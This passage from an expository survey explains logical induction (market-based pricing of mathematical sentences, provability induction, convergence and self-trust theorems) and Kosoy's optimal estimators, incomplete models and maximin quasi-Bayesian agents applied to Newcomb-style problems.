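A trader can profit even if the sentences it bets on are never proved or disproved. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten shares of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in all, and "A or B" is then proved. At least one of the two sentences is now true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, a profit of at least $5.

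### Theorems at eighty cents

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this as a general law. It can still prove each case by tracing the program's run on that input. Let the nth sentence be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". This sentence is quick to write down, but suppose its proof reaches the market only on day 2ⁿ. Suppose also that, for every n, the nth sentence costs 80 cents on day n.

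A trader that detects the pattern might buy one share every day. Each share will eventually pay a dollar, for a gain of 20 cents. But by day 1,024 the trader has spent $819.20, and only ten proofs have arrived. If nothing in the database links the remaining sentences to one another, there is a plausible world in which they are all false. In that world the trader has lost $809.20. Its worst-case loss keeps growing, so it does not count as exploiting the market.

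A more patient trader holds only one unsettled share at a time. It waits for the proof, then buys that day's sentence:

| Day of purchase | Price | Day the proof arrives | Total gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.80 | 2 | $0.20 |
| 2 | $0.80 | 4 | $0.40 |
| 4 | $0.80 | 16 | $0.60 |
| 16 | $0.80 | 65,536 | $0.80 |
| 65,536 | $0.80 | 2^65,536 | $1.00 |

After k proofs, with one more share outstanding, the trader's net gain is at least 0.20k − 0.80 dollars in every plausible world. Its net loss never exceeds 80 cents and its gains have no limit, so it exploits any market that keeps charging 80 cents.

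Raising the price to 90 cents would not help for long, because a similar trader would then gain 10 cents a time. At 99 cents the gain is a cent, which also adds up to an unlimited amount. For any threshold below a dollar, the price of the nth sentence on day n can therefore fall below the threshold only finitely many times. If Aₙ is the nth sentence,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(A_n) = 1$$

The price has to be high on day n, when the trader buys, even though the proof doesn't arrive until day 2ⁿ. If the market has learned the pattern by day 20, the price that day is nearly a dollar for a sentence whose proof will arrive on day 1,048,576. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced mathematical claims faster than he or anyone else could prove them. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had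 a proof.

This result, *provability induction*, holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are. The patient trader makes its fifth gain on a day whose number has nearly 20,000 digits, so its existence is little guide to how soon the market learns. Garrabrant and colleagues chose traders that made their own proofs easy, and they note that cleverer traders would profit sooner.

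### How the algorithm sets its prices

For any deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program whose prices meet the criterion. The program simulates the traders and chooses prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

The algorithm starts with a list of all efficient traders. No program can determine in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so each entry on the list pairs a program with a polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If this produces a valid order, the trader places it. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.

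Many traders on the list are reckless, and their losses could offset the gains of a good one. The algorithm therefore caps each trader's losses at a budget of b dollars. It scales down any order that could take the trader past this limit in some plausible world, and doesn't change the orders of a trader that never comes near the limit. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good trader needs, so the algorithm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget.

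Next it pools all the copies into a single large trader. The kth trader joins on day k, and its copy with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b), which means that the pool makes that fraction of the copy's trades. The pool's greatest possible loss is then

$$\sum_{k \ge 1}\sum_{b \ge 1} b\,2^{-k-b} = 2$$

dollars. Suppose the tenth trader could exploit the market with a budget of $3. Its copy has a weight of 1/8,192, so once it has gained $16,384 its contribution covers everything the others can lose. Its gains are unlimited, so the pool's gains are too. It follows that if the pool cannot exploit the market, no efficient trader can.

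The last step is to find prices at which the pool cannot gain. Suppose only one sentence is for sale, at a price p, and the pool contains two traders. The first has a weight of 1/2 and orders 0.9 − p shares, and the second has a weight of 1/4 and orders 0.3 − p shares, where a negative number means a sale. Their weighted orders add up to 0.525 − 0.75p shares, which is zero at a price of 70 cents. At that price, after weighting, the first trader buys a tenth of a share and the second sells a tenth, so the pool makes no net trade and cannot gain.

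With many sentences, each order may depend on all the prices at once. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the pool wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell:

$$F(p)_A = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p_A + s_A(p))\bigr)$$

Here p is the full list of prices and s_A(p) is the number of shares of A that the pool would buy at those prices. The adjustment is continuous because the traders' orders are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved, so some list of prices needs no adjustment. At those prices, the pool pays a full dollar for any share it buys and receives nothing for any share it sells, so it cannot profit from these trades in any world.

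The exact prices may not be fractions that a computer can write down. The algorithm therefore tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds prices at which the pool can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Those gains add up to less than $1 over all days, so the pool does not exploit the market.

This argument would fail without continuity. Programs can refer to their own code, so there is a sentence that says "on day n, this sentence costs less than 50 cents". It is true and worth a dollar if its price is below 50 cents, and worth nothing otherwise. A trader that could switch instantly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. Under the continuity rule, a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

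### What the criterion guarantees

The theorems below assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually proves everything that follows from them. Each proof describes a trader that would exploit any market for which the theorem was false.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and gain 20 cents a share each time. The trader must limit its holdings, for example to one share. If it bought ten shares before selling, then a hundred, then a thousand, its possible losses would keep growing even though it profited on each batch.

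Demski's selective prover could keep a Bayesian mathematician's probabilities changing forever. A logical inductor's probabilities settle whatever order the proofs arrive in, as long as a program could have produced that order. The theorem does not limit how many times a probability may swing before it settles.

The limiting prices also obey all the rules of probability. Suppose a proof shows that A and B cannot both be true, and their prices settle near 30 and 40 cents while "A or B" settles near 60. A trader can sell a share each of A and B for a total of 70 cents, buy a share of "A or B" for 60 and keep 10 cents. The payoffs cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader can repeat the trades every day. In the limit, theorems have probability 1 and refutable sentences have probability 0. As with Eisenstat's prior, a program can calculate the probabilities at each stage but not their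 limit.

A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up with a price strictly between 0 and 1. If its price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total, and there would always be a plausible world in which every share paid $1. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this result to infinite lists of axioms. An inductor that starts from pure logic gives a positive probability to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic at once, which Demski's 2012 prior could not do.

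As a result, the inductor never becomes certain of some general laws, such as "Peano arithmetic is consistent", whatever it learns about their instances. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches a dollar, but the price of the general statement does not. The inductor therefore does not meet Gaifman's condition on general laws. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Demski that no computable method can meet this condition while keeping even weak versions of the other properties.

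#### Patterns and frequencies

Provability induction covers sequences in which every sentence is a theorem. For the slow program, "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" are separate sentences, and exactly one of them is true for each input. A logical inductor's prices need not identify which one. But if the three prices on day n kept adding up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each and pay out only a dollar when the program finished. The sum therefore approaches a dollar, even for inputs that the program takes a very long time to process.

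If a sequence of sentences has no pattern to find, their prices approach the frequency with which they are true. The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out in decimal. Suppose the nth sentence is "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7". Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence *pseudorandom* with frequency 1/10 if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite part of it in which 7 appears at a different rate. If the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. Yuan explains that otherwise a bookie could keep making money by betting on more and more digits.

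The theorem depends on that condition, and nobody has shown that the digits of π satisfy it. The theorem also applies only to the price on day n. When a program later computes the digit, the price of that sentence moves to 0 or 1.

A related theorem concerns *calibration*, which means that claims given a probability of 80 per cent turn out true about 80 per cent of the time. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents settles down, it settles near 80 per cent. But it may not settle. For example, sentences might come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a group states that the same remote digit of π is even, and each group concerns a different digit. Fifty cents is a sensible price for each sentence. But if a group of a billion turns out true, the agent's 50-per-cent forecasts will look badly calibrated, and the next group may swing the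 proportion the other way. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning near the right value.

#### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A program calculates the prices, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. One example is the sentence "on day n, this sentence costs less than 80 cents", which has a new version for each day. A logical inductor's price for the day's version approaches 80 cents, getting so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 80 cents it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend can read their beliefs with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, the person will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and becoming confident that it is false would make it true.

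The market also cannot predictably raise or lower its own later prices. Let f(n) be a later day, such as 2n, that a program can calculate without taking too long. Then

$$P_n(A_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\bigl[P_{f(n)}(A_n)\bigr] \to 0$$

where 𝔼ₙ is the expected value that the market on day n gives to the later price. It works this out from its prices for sentences such as "the later price will exceed 0.3". If the market expected a sentence that costs 20 cents today to cost 90 cents later, a trader could buy it now.

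Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger form of trust. Roughly, conditional on its later price for a sentence exceeding 95 cents, the market's current probability for that sentence is at least 95 per cent, even if its unconditional probability is low. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at 95 cents with a gradual one, because sentences about their own prices would otherwise be counterexamples.

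Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that try to verify their successors by proof. A logical inductor avoids this obstacle because its trust in its later beliefs is approximate and improves with experience. But an agent verifying a successor also needs to know that the successor will act well on its beliefs, and the theorem about self-trust does not show this.

### Where the logic is

Logic enters the market through the bets and the worlds. When a sentence appears in Dₙ, its share becomes worth a dollar in every plausible world. Truth tables then rule out further worlds, which gives anyone holding shares in both A and B a sure profit once "A or B" has a proof. The traders do not have to use logic. They can extrapolate from past cases, copy yesterday's price movements or run a neural network, as long as they produce their orders in time.

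In the discussion below Yuan's article, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen applied this to mathematical insight. If mathematicians make creative leaps by a procedure that a polynomial-time program could carry out, then some trader on the list uses that procedure, and the market must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions. The same holds for analogies between two fields if they appear as correlated sequences of sentences. Mike Shulman, another participant, doubted that many real analogies could be put in that form. This restriction is serious because a mathematician often sees a resemblance between two theories long before anyone can list matching statements in each.

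A logical inductor uses some logic internally, because capping a trader's losses means checking which combinations of true and false obey the truth tables. The algorithm doesn't search for proofs, though, and takes its theorems from the deductive process. Its prices respect logic only in the limit. The market may underprice a theorem for some time after its proof arrives, and the criterion allows this as long as it eventually stops.

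Logic is most prominent in the theory. Stating the criterion requires both the settled sentences and the plausible worlds. But Garrabrant and colleagues describe their notion of deduction as "rather barren", because a deductive process is just a growing list of sentences. The algorithm would run the same way if the list contained weather reports. It becomes a theory of mathematical reasoning when the list contains theorems. Someone who wanted to keep logic out of the foundations could call the list feedback, and would then only have to explain why the foundations include truth tables.

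### How it departs from Bayesian updating

A Bayesian agent gets today's probabilities from yesterday's by Bayes' rule, whereas a logical inductor works out a new set of balancing prices every day. Those prices may differ from yesterday's even if no relevant proof has arrived, since new traders have joined and the existing ones have had more time to calculate. I. J. Good wanted probabilities to change like this, through thinking alone.

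Traders also differ from Bayesian hypotheses. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the agent might observe, and only one hypothesis can be true. The trader that compares A with "not not A" bets on nothing else, and it can profit alongside thousands of traders that specialize in other subjects. The weights in the pool are shares of a betting fund, so although they look like a prior, they don't express the probability that a trader is right.

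On any given day the prices may also break the rules of probability. The probability of A given B is normally P(A and B)/P(B). Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs 1 cent, because the prices do not yet reflect how the two are related. The formula would make A 1,200 per cent likely given B, so they cap the ratio at 1.

Conditioning still works well over time. If a logical inductor's prices are conditioned on B each day, the result is a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B. A logical inductor also keeps the Bayesian property that an agent should not expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction, but it does not use Bayes' rule to get from one day's beliefs to the next. Eisenstat's later prior does use Bayes' rule, and its probabilities still converge, but it has no comparable ability to pick up patterns.

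### Slow, late and possibly wrong for now

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They do not give its running time, which depends on how the traders and possible prices are listed. Some steps clearly take a lot of computation. If the traders' orders involve 100 logically unrelated sentences, checking every combination of true and false means going through 2^100, or about 10^30, cases. Restricting the traders to, say, n² steps would allow faster inductors, but these inductors would miss patterns that take longer to find.

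No program can calculate in general how long a logical inductor will take to price a theorem accurately, either. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin, and name a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the sentence's price after the days named for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below a dollar, so the price eventually falls outside a margin after the named day. Since no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic, no such program exists for any logical inductor. This does not rule out useful rates for narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying the trade-off between speed and running time.

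A logical inductor's prices can be arbitrarily bad on any finite number of days, because a trader can make only a finite profit on those days. For example, one can set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. The Open Philanthropy reviewer who objected to guarantees in the limit could have objected to every theorem above for the same reason.

The criterion explains a great deal about what good mathematical judgement tends towards, with one assumption, and this weakness matters less for that use. The criterion gives much less help to someone who has to decide tomorrow whether to rely on a conjecture, because it does not distinguish an inductor that has already learned the relevant pattern from one that will learn it in a million years.

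The algorithm also cannot prioritize the questions that matter. An agent deciding whether a bridge design is safe would want to spend its time on sentences about the bridge, but the market deals with whatever the traders bring up. David Corfield, who had written about Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, raised a related point in the discussion of Yuan's article. He considered what gives a mathematician good grounds for believing a conjecture to be one of the most interesting questions, and expected to find little about it in the paper. Yuan replied that how people actually reason is probably a matter for cognitive science, and that the paper is about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power should reason.

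### Traders as scientific theories

Some later writers have treated logical induction as a general theory of knowledge, in which traders correspond to scientific theories. It can be applied beyond mathematics by extending the language with symbols that the axioms don't constrain and using them to represent a sequence of observations. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices then give every finite sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. Some sequences get far more, because the limiting prices can give weight to complete theories of arithmetic to which Solomonoff induction gives none.

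The comparison between traders and scientific theories is attractive because a real theory usually covers only part of the world. A theory of the tides makes no predictions about heredity, and nobody considers this a flaw. Likewise, a trader need not bet on most sentences. Traders, like theories, must also make their predictions before the answers are known.

Profit is a poor measure of truth, however. If ten identical traders split the profit that one would have made, each earns a tenth as much but is just as accurate. A trader can also profit from price differences, such as one between A and "not not A", without any model of the world. A trader's starting weight also means little, because it depends on the trader's position in the list, and the proof works for any list that includes every trader.

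Old evidence is also a problem, because the kth trader starts on day k and earns nothing for explaining sentences whose prices have already settled. A trader using general relativity that joined such a market in 1915 would have gained nothing from explaining Garber's example, Mercury's orbit. One could let new traders bet on past prices, but their bets would have changed those prices, so it isn't clear what they should have earned. When scientists build a new theory by repairing an old one, it keeps much of the credit the original earned. But the algorithm's list of traders is fixed from the start, and a corrected version of a successful trader has to build up its winnings from nothing.

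## Quasi-Bayesian agents and incomplete models, 2016 to 2020

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences that nobody will ever settle. In the same year, *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) approached logical uncertainty through computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and other resources a problem takes to solve, without using sentences or proofs.

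### The best guess a fast program can make

Kosoy's opening example is a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you ten to one that the number is not prime. You can't factor it in your head, but the 1/ln N estimate gives it about a 6 per cent chance of being prime. The number is odd, which doubles the chance, and it is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and 5/4, for a total of about 22 per cent. At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1 in 11. You would lose, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099, but accepting was still sensible.

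Kosoy finds it much less clear that a sentence like "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability. (A perfect number, such as 6, is the sum of its smaller divisors.) Anyone can settle the bet on the number plate in a known amount of time, but a bet on odd perfect numbers might stay open forever. Even a proof would settle it only if both sides trusted that the axioms are consistent. Logical induction values open bets in every plausible world, whereas Kosoy leaves such sentences out.

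Her theory applies to families of questions. For each size k, there is a probability distribution Dᵏ over questions of that size. For example, one could pick a random k-digit number and ask whether its largest prime factor ends in 7, which nobody knows how to work out quickly for large numbers. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A program P that runs in polynomial time is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

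$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\bigl[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon(k)$$

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. In words, no fast program has a noticeably smaller average squared error on large questions. Squared error is a suitable measure because it rewards honest probabilities. If 22 per cent of the answers are yes and nothing distinguishes the questions, the constant guess with the smallest average error is 0.22.

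Under some technical conditions, these estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Among questions with an estimate near 30 per cent, about 30 per cent have the answer yes, and estimates for mutually exclusive answers add up correctly. Cryptography provides an example where the best estimate is 1/2. A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert, and for some of these functions, no fast program can use the output to guess a particular bit of the input noticeably better than chance. If one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved, the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator of such a bit, even if the output completely determines it.

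The theory also gives meaning to some questions about impossible cases. In classical logic anything follows from a false premise, so it is useless to ask what a number would be like if it had a property it lacks. Kosoy shows that if the property is hard enough for fast programs to rule out, any two optimal estimators for the "what if" question nearly agree on average, even on numbers without the property. This is some progress on the problem behind the agent that took $5 instead of $10, although agreement between estimators does not show that their answer is a good basis for decisions.

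Optimal estimators do not always exist. They do exist, with a more lenient error term, if a fast program can generate questions along with their answers. For example, someone who can't factor large numbers can still multiply primes to make factoring questions whose answers they know. Kosoy's estimator generates a batch of solved questions, tries every short program on them, and uses the program with the smallest squared error.

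There is no such help when each size has only one question, as with "the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is a 7". One program always answers 1 and another always answers 0. Both are fast, and for every k one of them is exactly right. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as whichever is right, so it must answer nearly every question correctly. If no fast program can do that, the problem has no optimal estimator. A logical inductor would assign these sentences a probability of about 10% if the digits are pseudorandom.

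The definition uses programs, running times and errors, but not proof. Kosoy can therefore treat some logical uncertainty without using logic in either the theory or the agent. However, the definition does not cover single conjectures, which are much of what mathematicians care about.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

Kosoy was also working on agents in a world too complicated for them to model. Her early essay *Attacking the Grain of Truth Problem Using Bayes-Savage Agents* begins with two interacting agents of equal power. To predict the other exactly, each would have to simulate it, and the simulations would never finish. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had dealt with this by giving agents a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. Kosoy objected that no real agent could use one, and that the results required every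 agent to use the same one.

An agent might still notice some facts about an opponent it cannot simulate. In the essay's simplest example, an agent will see two bits and knows only that they will differ. It has no specific probability for either 01 or 10. The probability distributions over the four sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a tetrahedron with a sequence at each corner, and those consistent with the agent's knowledge form the edge between 01 and 10.

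An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions over everything the agent might observe. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, as on the edge of the tetrahedron. The agent has no probabilities for which member is the true distribution. This is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) shows how to make predictions from hypotheses of this kind. In its main example, every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it. A simpler case is a sequence whose even-numbered bits are all 0 and whose odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The incomplete model "every even-numbered bit is 0" contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to those bits being 0, whatever it predicts for the odd-numbered bits.

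A Bayesian with a short list of complete hypotheses can miss a pattern even when one of those hypotheses predicts it correctly. Suppose it has two hypotheses about a sequence of bits. Under the first, even bits are always 0 and each odd bit has a 1 per cent chance of being a 1. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin toss. If the even bits are all 0s and half of the odd bits are 1s, a typical stretch of four bits contains one odd 1 and one odd 0. The first hypothesis gives this stretch a probability of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, and the second gives it 1/16, or about 0.06. The second hypothesis soon dominates because the first predicts the odd bits so badly. The Bayesian keeps giving each even bit a 50 per cent chance of being a 1, although it has never seen an even 1.

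Adding the hypothesis "even bits are 0 and odd bits are fair coin tosses" would solve the problem here, and Solomonoff induction already includes that hypothesis among its programs. Kosoy's early essay mentions an open question from Marcus Hutter about whether Solomonoff induction can learn a partial pattern in a sequence that no program can compute. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) had already shown that it can if one rescales its predictions so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. Without rescaling, it can miss very simple patterns.

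The known bounds are much weaker for partial patterns than for complete ones. If a program of k bits generates the entire sequence, Solomonoff induction's error probabilities sum to at most about 0.69k plus a constant. For a pattern that fixes only some of the bits, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives a bound on the sum of the squared errors that grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. The paper also gives a polynomial bound for a special case that limits the program's running time.

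A Bayesian with enough hypotheses can learn that the even bits are 0, but it has no general guarantee of learning whatever partial truths its hypotheses contain. The standard convergence theorem assumes realizability, which fails here because no program can compute the true sequence.

#### The forecasting theorem

Kosoy's theorem starts from any countable list of incomplete models, which means a list that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. It states that there is a single forecaster F such that, if the true distribution belongs to a model M on the list, then with probability 1

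$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\bigl(F_n(x_{<n}),\,M_n(x_{<n})\bigr) = 0$$

Here x_{<n} is the sequence of observations so far, Fₙ is the forecast for the rest of the sequence, and Mₙ is, roughly, the model with each member conditioned on those observations. dₙ is the distance from the forecast to the nearest member of Mₙ, with less weight given to the distant future.

In the example, the forecaster's probability that the next even bit is 0 approaches 1, as does its probability that the even bit a hundred places later is 0. The theorem gives no guarantee about the odd bits, because the model doesn't constrain them. If the list also contains "every tenth odd bit is a 1" and this is true too, the forecaster learns both patterns without needing a hypothesis that combines them. The rest of the sequence can be arbitrarily adversarial and may even depend on the forecasts.

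The proof adapts a betting argument from logical induction. Kosoy renames the traders *gamblers* and treats the forecast as the market's prices. A fixed-point theorem again guarantees prices at which the pooled gamblers cannot make a net profit, so a gambler whose losses stay limited can make only a limited profit.

Each incomplete model is assigned gamblers whose bets are good if the model is true. If the model requires even bits to be 0 and the forecast gives the next one an 80 per cent chance of being 0, a gambler buys a share in 0 for 80 cents and is sure to make 20 cents. Other models allow only bets that are profitable on average. Suppose each reading of a sensor is 0, 1 or 2, and the model requires each value to have a probability of at least 0.1. This covers any process seen through a sensor that gives a random reading 30 per cent of the time. If the forecast gives 0 a probability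 of 0.05, a gambler can pay 5 cents for a share that is worth at least 10 cents on average. The gambler may lose nine such bets in ten, so it waits until earlier bets are nearly settled before placing more. If the forecasts kept straying from the model, the gambler's winnings would almost surely grow without limit, but the prices are set so that this can't happen.

Convexity ensures that a suitable bet exists. If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, then by the Hahn–Banach theorem a flat surface separates the two, and this surface corresponds to a bet that is favourable under every member of the set. A model containing only "heads has probability 0.2" and "heads has probability 0.8" is not convex. A forecast of 0.5 matches neither member, but no bet at that price is favourable under both.

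MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the result, presents it as a sign that the methods of logical induction are useful for predicting sequences that have nothing to do with logic. That seems right, since the argument needs only feedback and a set of possibilities that the feedback has not yet excluded. Observations supply both here, as proofs and truth tables do in logical induction. But the theorem is weaker in one respect, because Kosoy leaves out computing time and proves only that a forecaster exists, while Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm, though a slow one. Neither result shows how soon learning happens.

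### From forecasts to actions

Methods that assume nothing about the environment already had performance guarantees, but Kosoy explains in *Towards Learning Incomplete Models Using Inner Prediction Markets* that they are weak at long-term planning. A forecaster that learns only from how its ten-year predictions turn out gets one independent test every ten years. A Bayesian can learn a model from daily observations and use it to plan a decade ahead, but only if the model is right. Kosoy hoped that an agent could learn a simple incomplete model just as quickly and use it for long-term plans, however complicated the rest of the world was.

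Choosing an action from an incomplete model takes a new decision rule, because the members of the set may disagree about which action has the highest expected reward. Kosoy tried several rules, including one that maximised expected reward under the market's current forecast. By 2019 she had settled on *maximin*, which chooses the policy whose worst case is best. A *quasi-Bayesian agent* has a prior over incomplete models and chooses

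$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i w_i \min_{\mu\in M_i} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}[U]$$

where wᵢ is the prior probability of model Mᵢ and U is the total reward. The agent finds each policy's worst expected reward within each model, then averages these figures using the prior. If every model contains a single distribution, there is no worst case to find and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

Kosoy describes the minimum as a game against an imaginary opponent called Murphy, after Murphy's law, who chooses whatever is worst for the agent wherever a model doesn't specify what happens. Suppose an agent may bet a dollar at even odds on each bit of a sequence, and its only model is that the even-numbered bits are 0. It bets on 0 for each of those bits and gains a dollar each time. It doesn't bet on a particular value for the odd-numbered bits, because Murphy would choose the other one.

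Kosoy wants a guarantee that whenever the environment satisfies one of the models in the prior, the agent's expected reward converges to at least that model's maximin value. In her words, such an agent can exploit "any true property of the environment it can understand". She had proved an early version for agents whose actions don't affect what they observe. When actions do affect observations, the agent has to explore, and it may fall into a trap while exploring. The guarantee therefore holds only for collections of models that an agent can learn safely, and in 2019 Kosoy still had to work out which ones those were.

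Kosoy had originally rejected maximin because of a problem with exploration. *Attacking the Grain of Truth Problem* considers a row of levers that pay off at unknown rates, and puts every possible combination of rates into one incomplete model. However well a lever has paid so far, the model still allows all the levers to pay nothing from now on, so no policy guarantees any payoff and maximin ranks the levers equally. The essay instead recommends Leonard Savage's rule of minimising worst-case regret. Kosoy later returned to maximin, partly because the mathematics was simpler.

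A quasi-Bayesian agent can avoid the problem with levers if its prior contains separate models such as "the left lever pays at least 70 per cent of the time". Each of these guarantees a reward that the agent can learn to collect. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties get probabilities in the prior and which stay inside a model for Murphy to settle, and maximin does not determine how to divide them.

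### Letting Murphy do the predicting

Kosoy also uses Murphy to handle Omega. Wherever Omega would predict the agent's choice, Murphy guesses it, and the agent cannot see the guess. If the agent's choice differs from the guess, the agent receives a very large reward, which Kosoy calls *Nirvana*. Otherwise the problem continues as usual. In Newcomb's problem, a model that only left the contents of the opaque box unspecified would not work, because Murphy would always leave the box empty and the agent would take both boxes for the sure $1,000.

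Since Murphy wants the agent to do badly, Murphy avoids wrong guesses. Taking one box therefore guarantees $1,000,000, while taking both guarantees only $1,000, so a maximin agent takes one box. The agent behaves as if its choice controlled the prediction, although its model contains no theory of how the two are connected.

*Counterfactual mugging* is a harder test. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for a small payment. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent a large prize, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent asked to pay knows that the coin landed tails and that paying won't win it anything on this toss. But agents that would pay do better on average.

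Kosoy works through a repeated version with a prize of 1 and a payment of 0.1. The reward for proving Murphy wrong is 2, minus the payment if the agent pays. The agent sees only its rewards and whether Omega has asked it to pay.

| | Murphy guesses "pay" | Murphy guesses "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Tails, and the agent pays | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Tails, and the agent refuses | 2 | 0 |
| Average per round for an agent that pays | 0.45 | 0.95 |
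| Average per round for an agent that refuses | 1.5 | 0 |

With a policy of paying, the agent gets ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.45 per round if Murphy guesses right, and more if Murphy guesses wrong. With a policy of refusing, it gets 0 if Murphy guesses right and 1.5 otherwise. The worst cases are 0.45 and 0, so a maximin agent pays. (Kosoy states the figure of 0.45, and the other averages follow from her rewards by arithmetic.)

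An agent that treated Murphy's guess as a 50/50 chance, independent of its own policy, would value paying at (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70 and refusing at (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75. The maximin rule is therefore essential here, because an agent that expected to collect the large rewards for wrong guesses would mistakenly refuse.

The bonus is essential too. Without it, a paying agent whom Murphy expected to refuse would get nothing on heads and lose 0.1 on tails, an average of −0.05. Refusing would guarantee 0, so a maximin agent would refuse. In this example, any bonus above 0.1 makes the agent pay, and a bonus of 1 or more guarantees it the full average of 0.45.

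The agent must also choose its whole policy before the coin lands. If it waited until Omega asked for the money and then applied maximin to the rest of the round, it would refuse, because the worst case would be −0.1 for paying and 0 for refusing. Kosoy had already noted in the early essay that an agent with incomplete models cannot in general re-optimise after each observation and still carry out its original plan. Agents in that essay had to fix their policies in advance.

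The method extends to an Omega that sometimes makes mistakes. The agent models it as a perfect predictor plus random noise, and gets the bonus only if the perfect part is wrong. If noise reversed the prediction 10 per cent of the time when Omega decided whether to award the prize, paying would guarantee 0.40 per round and refusing would guarantee 0.05.

### When a digit replaces the coin

In *counterlogical mugging*, also called logical counterfactual mugging, a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Omega might ask for the payment if a distant digit of π is odd. If the digit is even, Omega awards the prize if it predicted that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. This is more puzzling than the coin version because an odd digit of π is odd in every possible world, so an agent that imagines it being even is imagining a contradiction.

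Kosoy answers that her construction still works, because the agent cannot tell a pseudorandom sequence from a random one if it has no more computing power than the definition of pseudorandomness allows. Suppose the game repeats with a new digit each round, and the parities of the digits are pseudorandom for this agent. Nothing it observes will be evidence against a model in which Omega tosses a fair coin, so it learns to pay, as it did with the coin. Her optimal estimators support this step by showing how a fully determined bit can have 1/2 as its best estimate for every fast program.

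The agent doesn't need a sentence about π or an account of what would follow if an odd digit were even, so in this problem, at least, Kosoy doesn't need to put logic inside the agent. The theory still has to refer to computation, because "pseudorandom" makes sense only relative to what the agent can compute.

This argument covers less than the original puzzle because it applies to a long series of digits, not to a single decision about one digit. It also requires the prior to include a model in which the digits are coin tosses. If the agent's only model left the digits open, Murphy would make them all odd, so the agent would lose 0.1 per round by paying and, following maximin, would refuse. And an agent fast enough to compute the digits would not find them random. Kosoy's sketch of Turing reinforcement learning, in which agents can run programs on a separate computer, partly addresses such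 cases by making the choice of policy depend on the learner's power without that computer.

### What the reward for a wrong guess means

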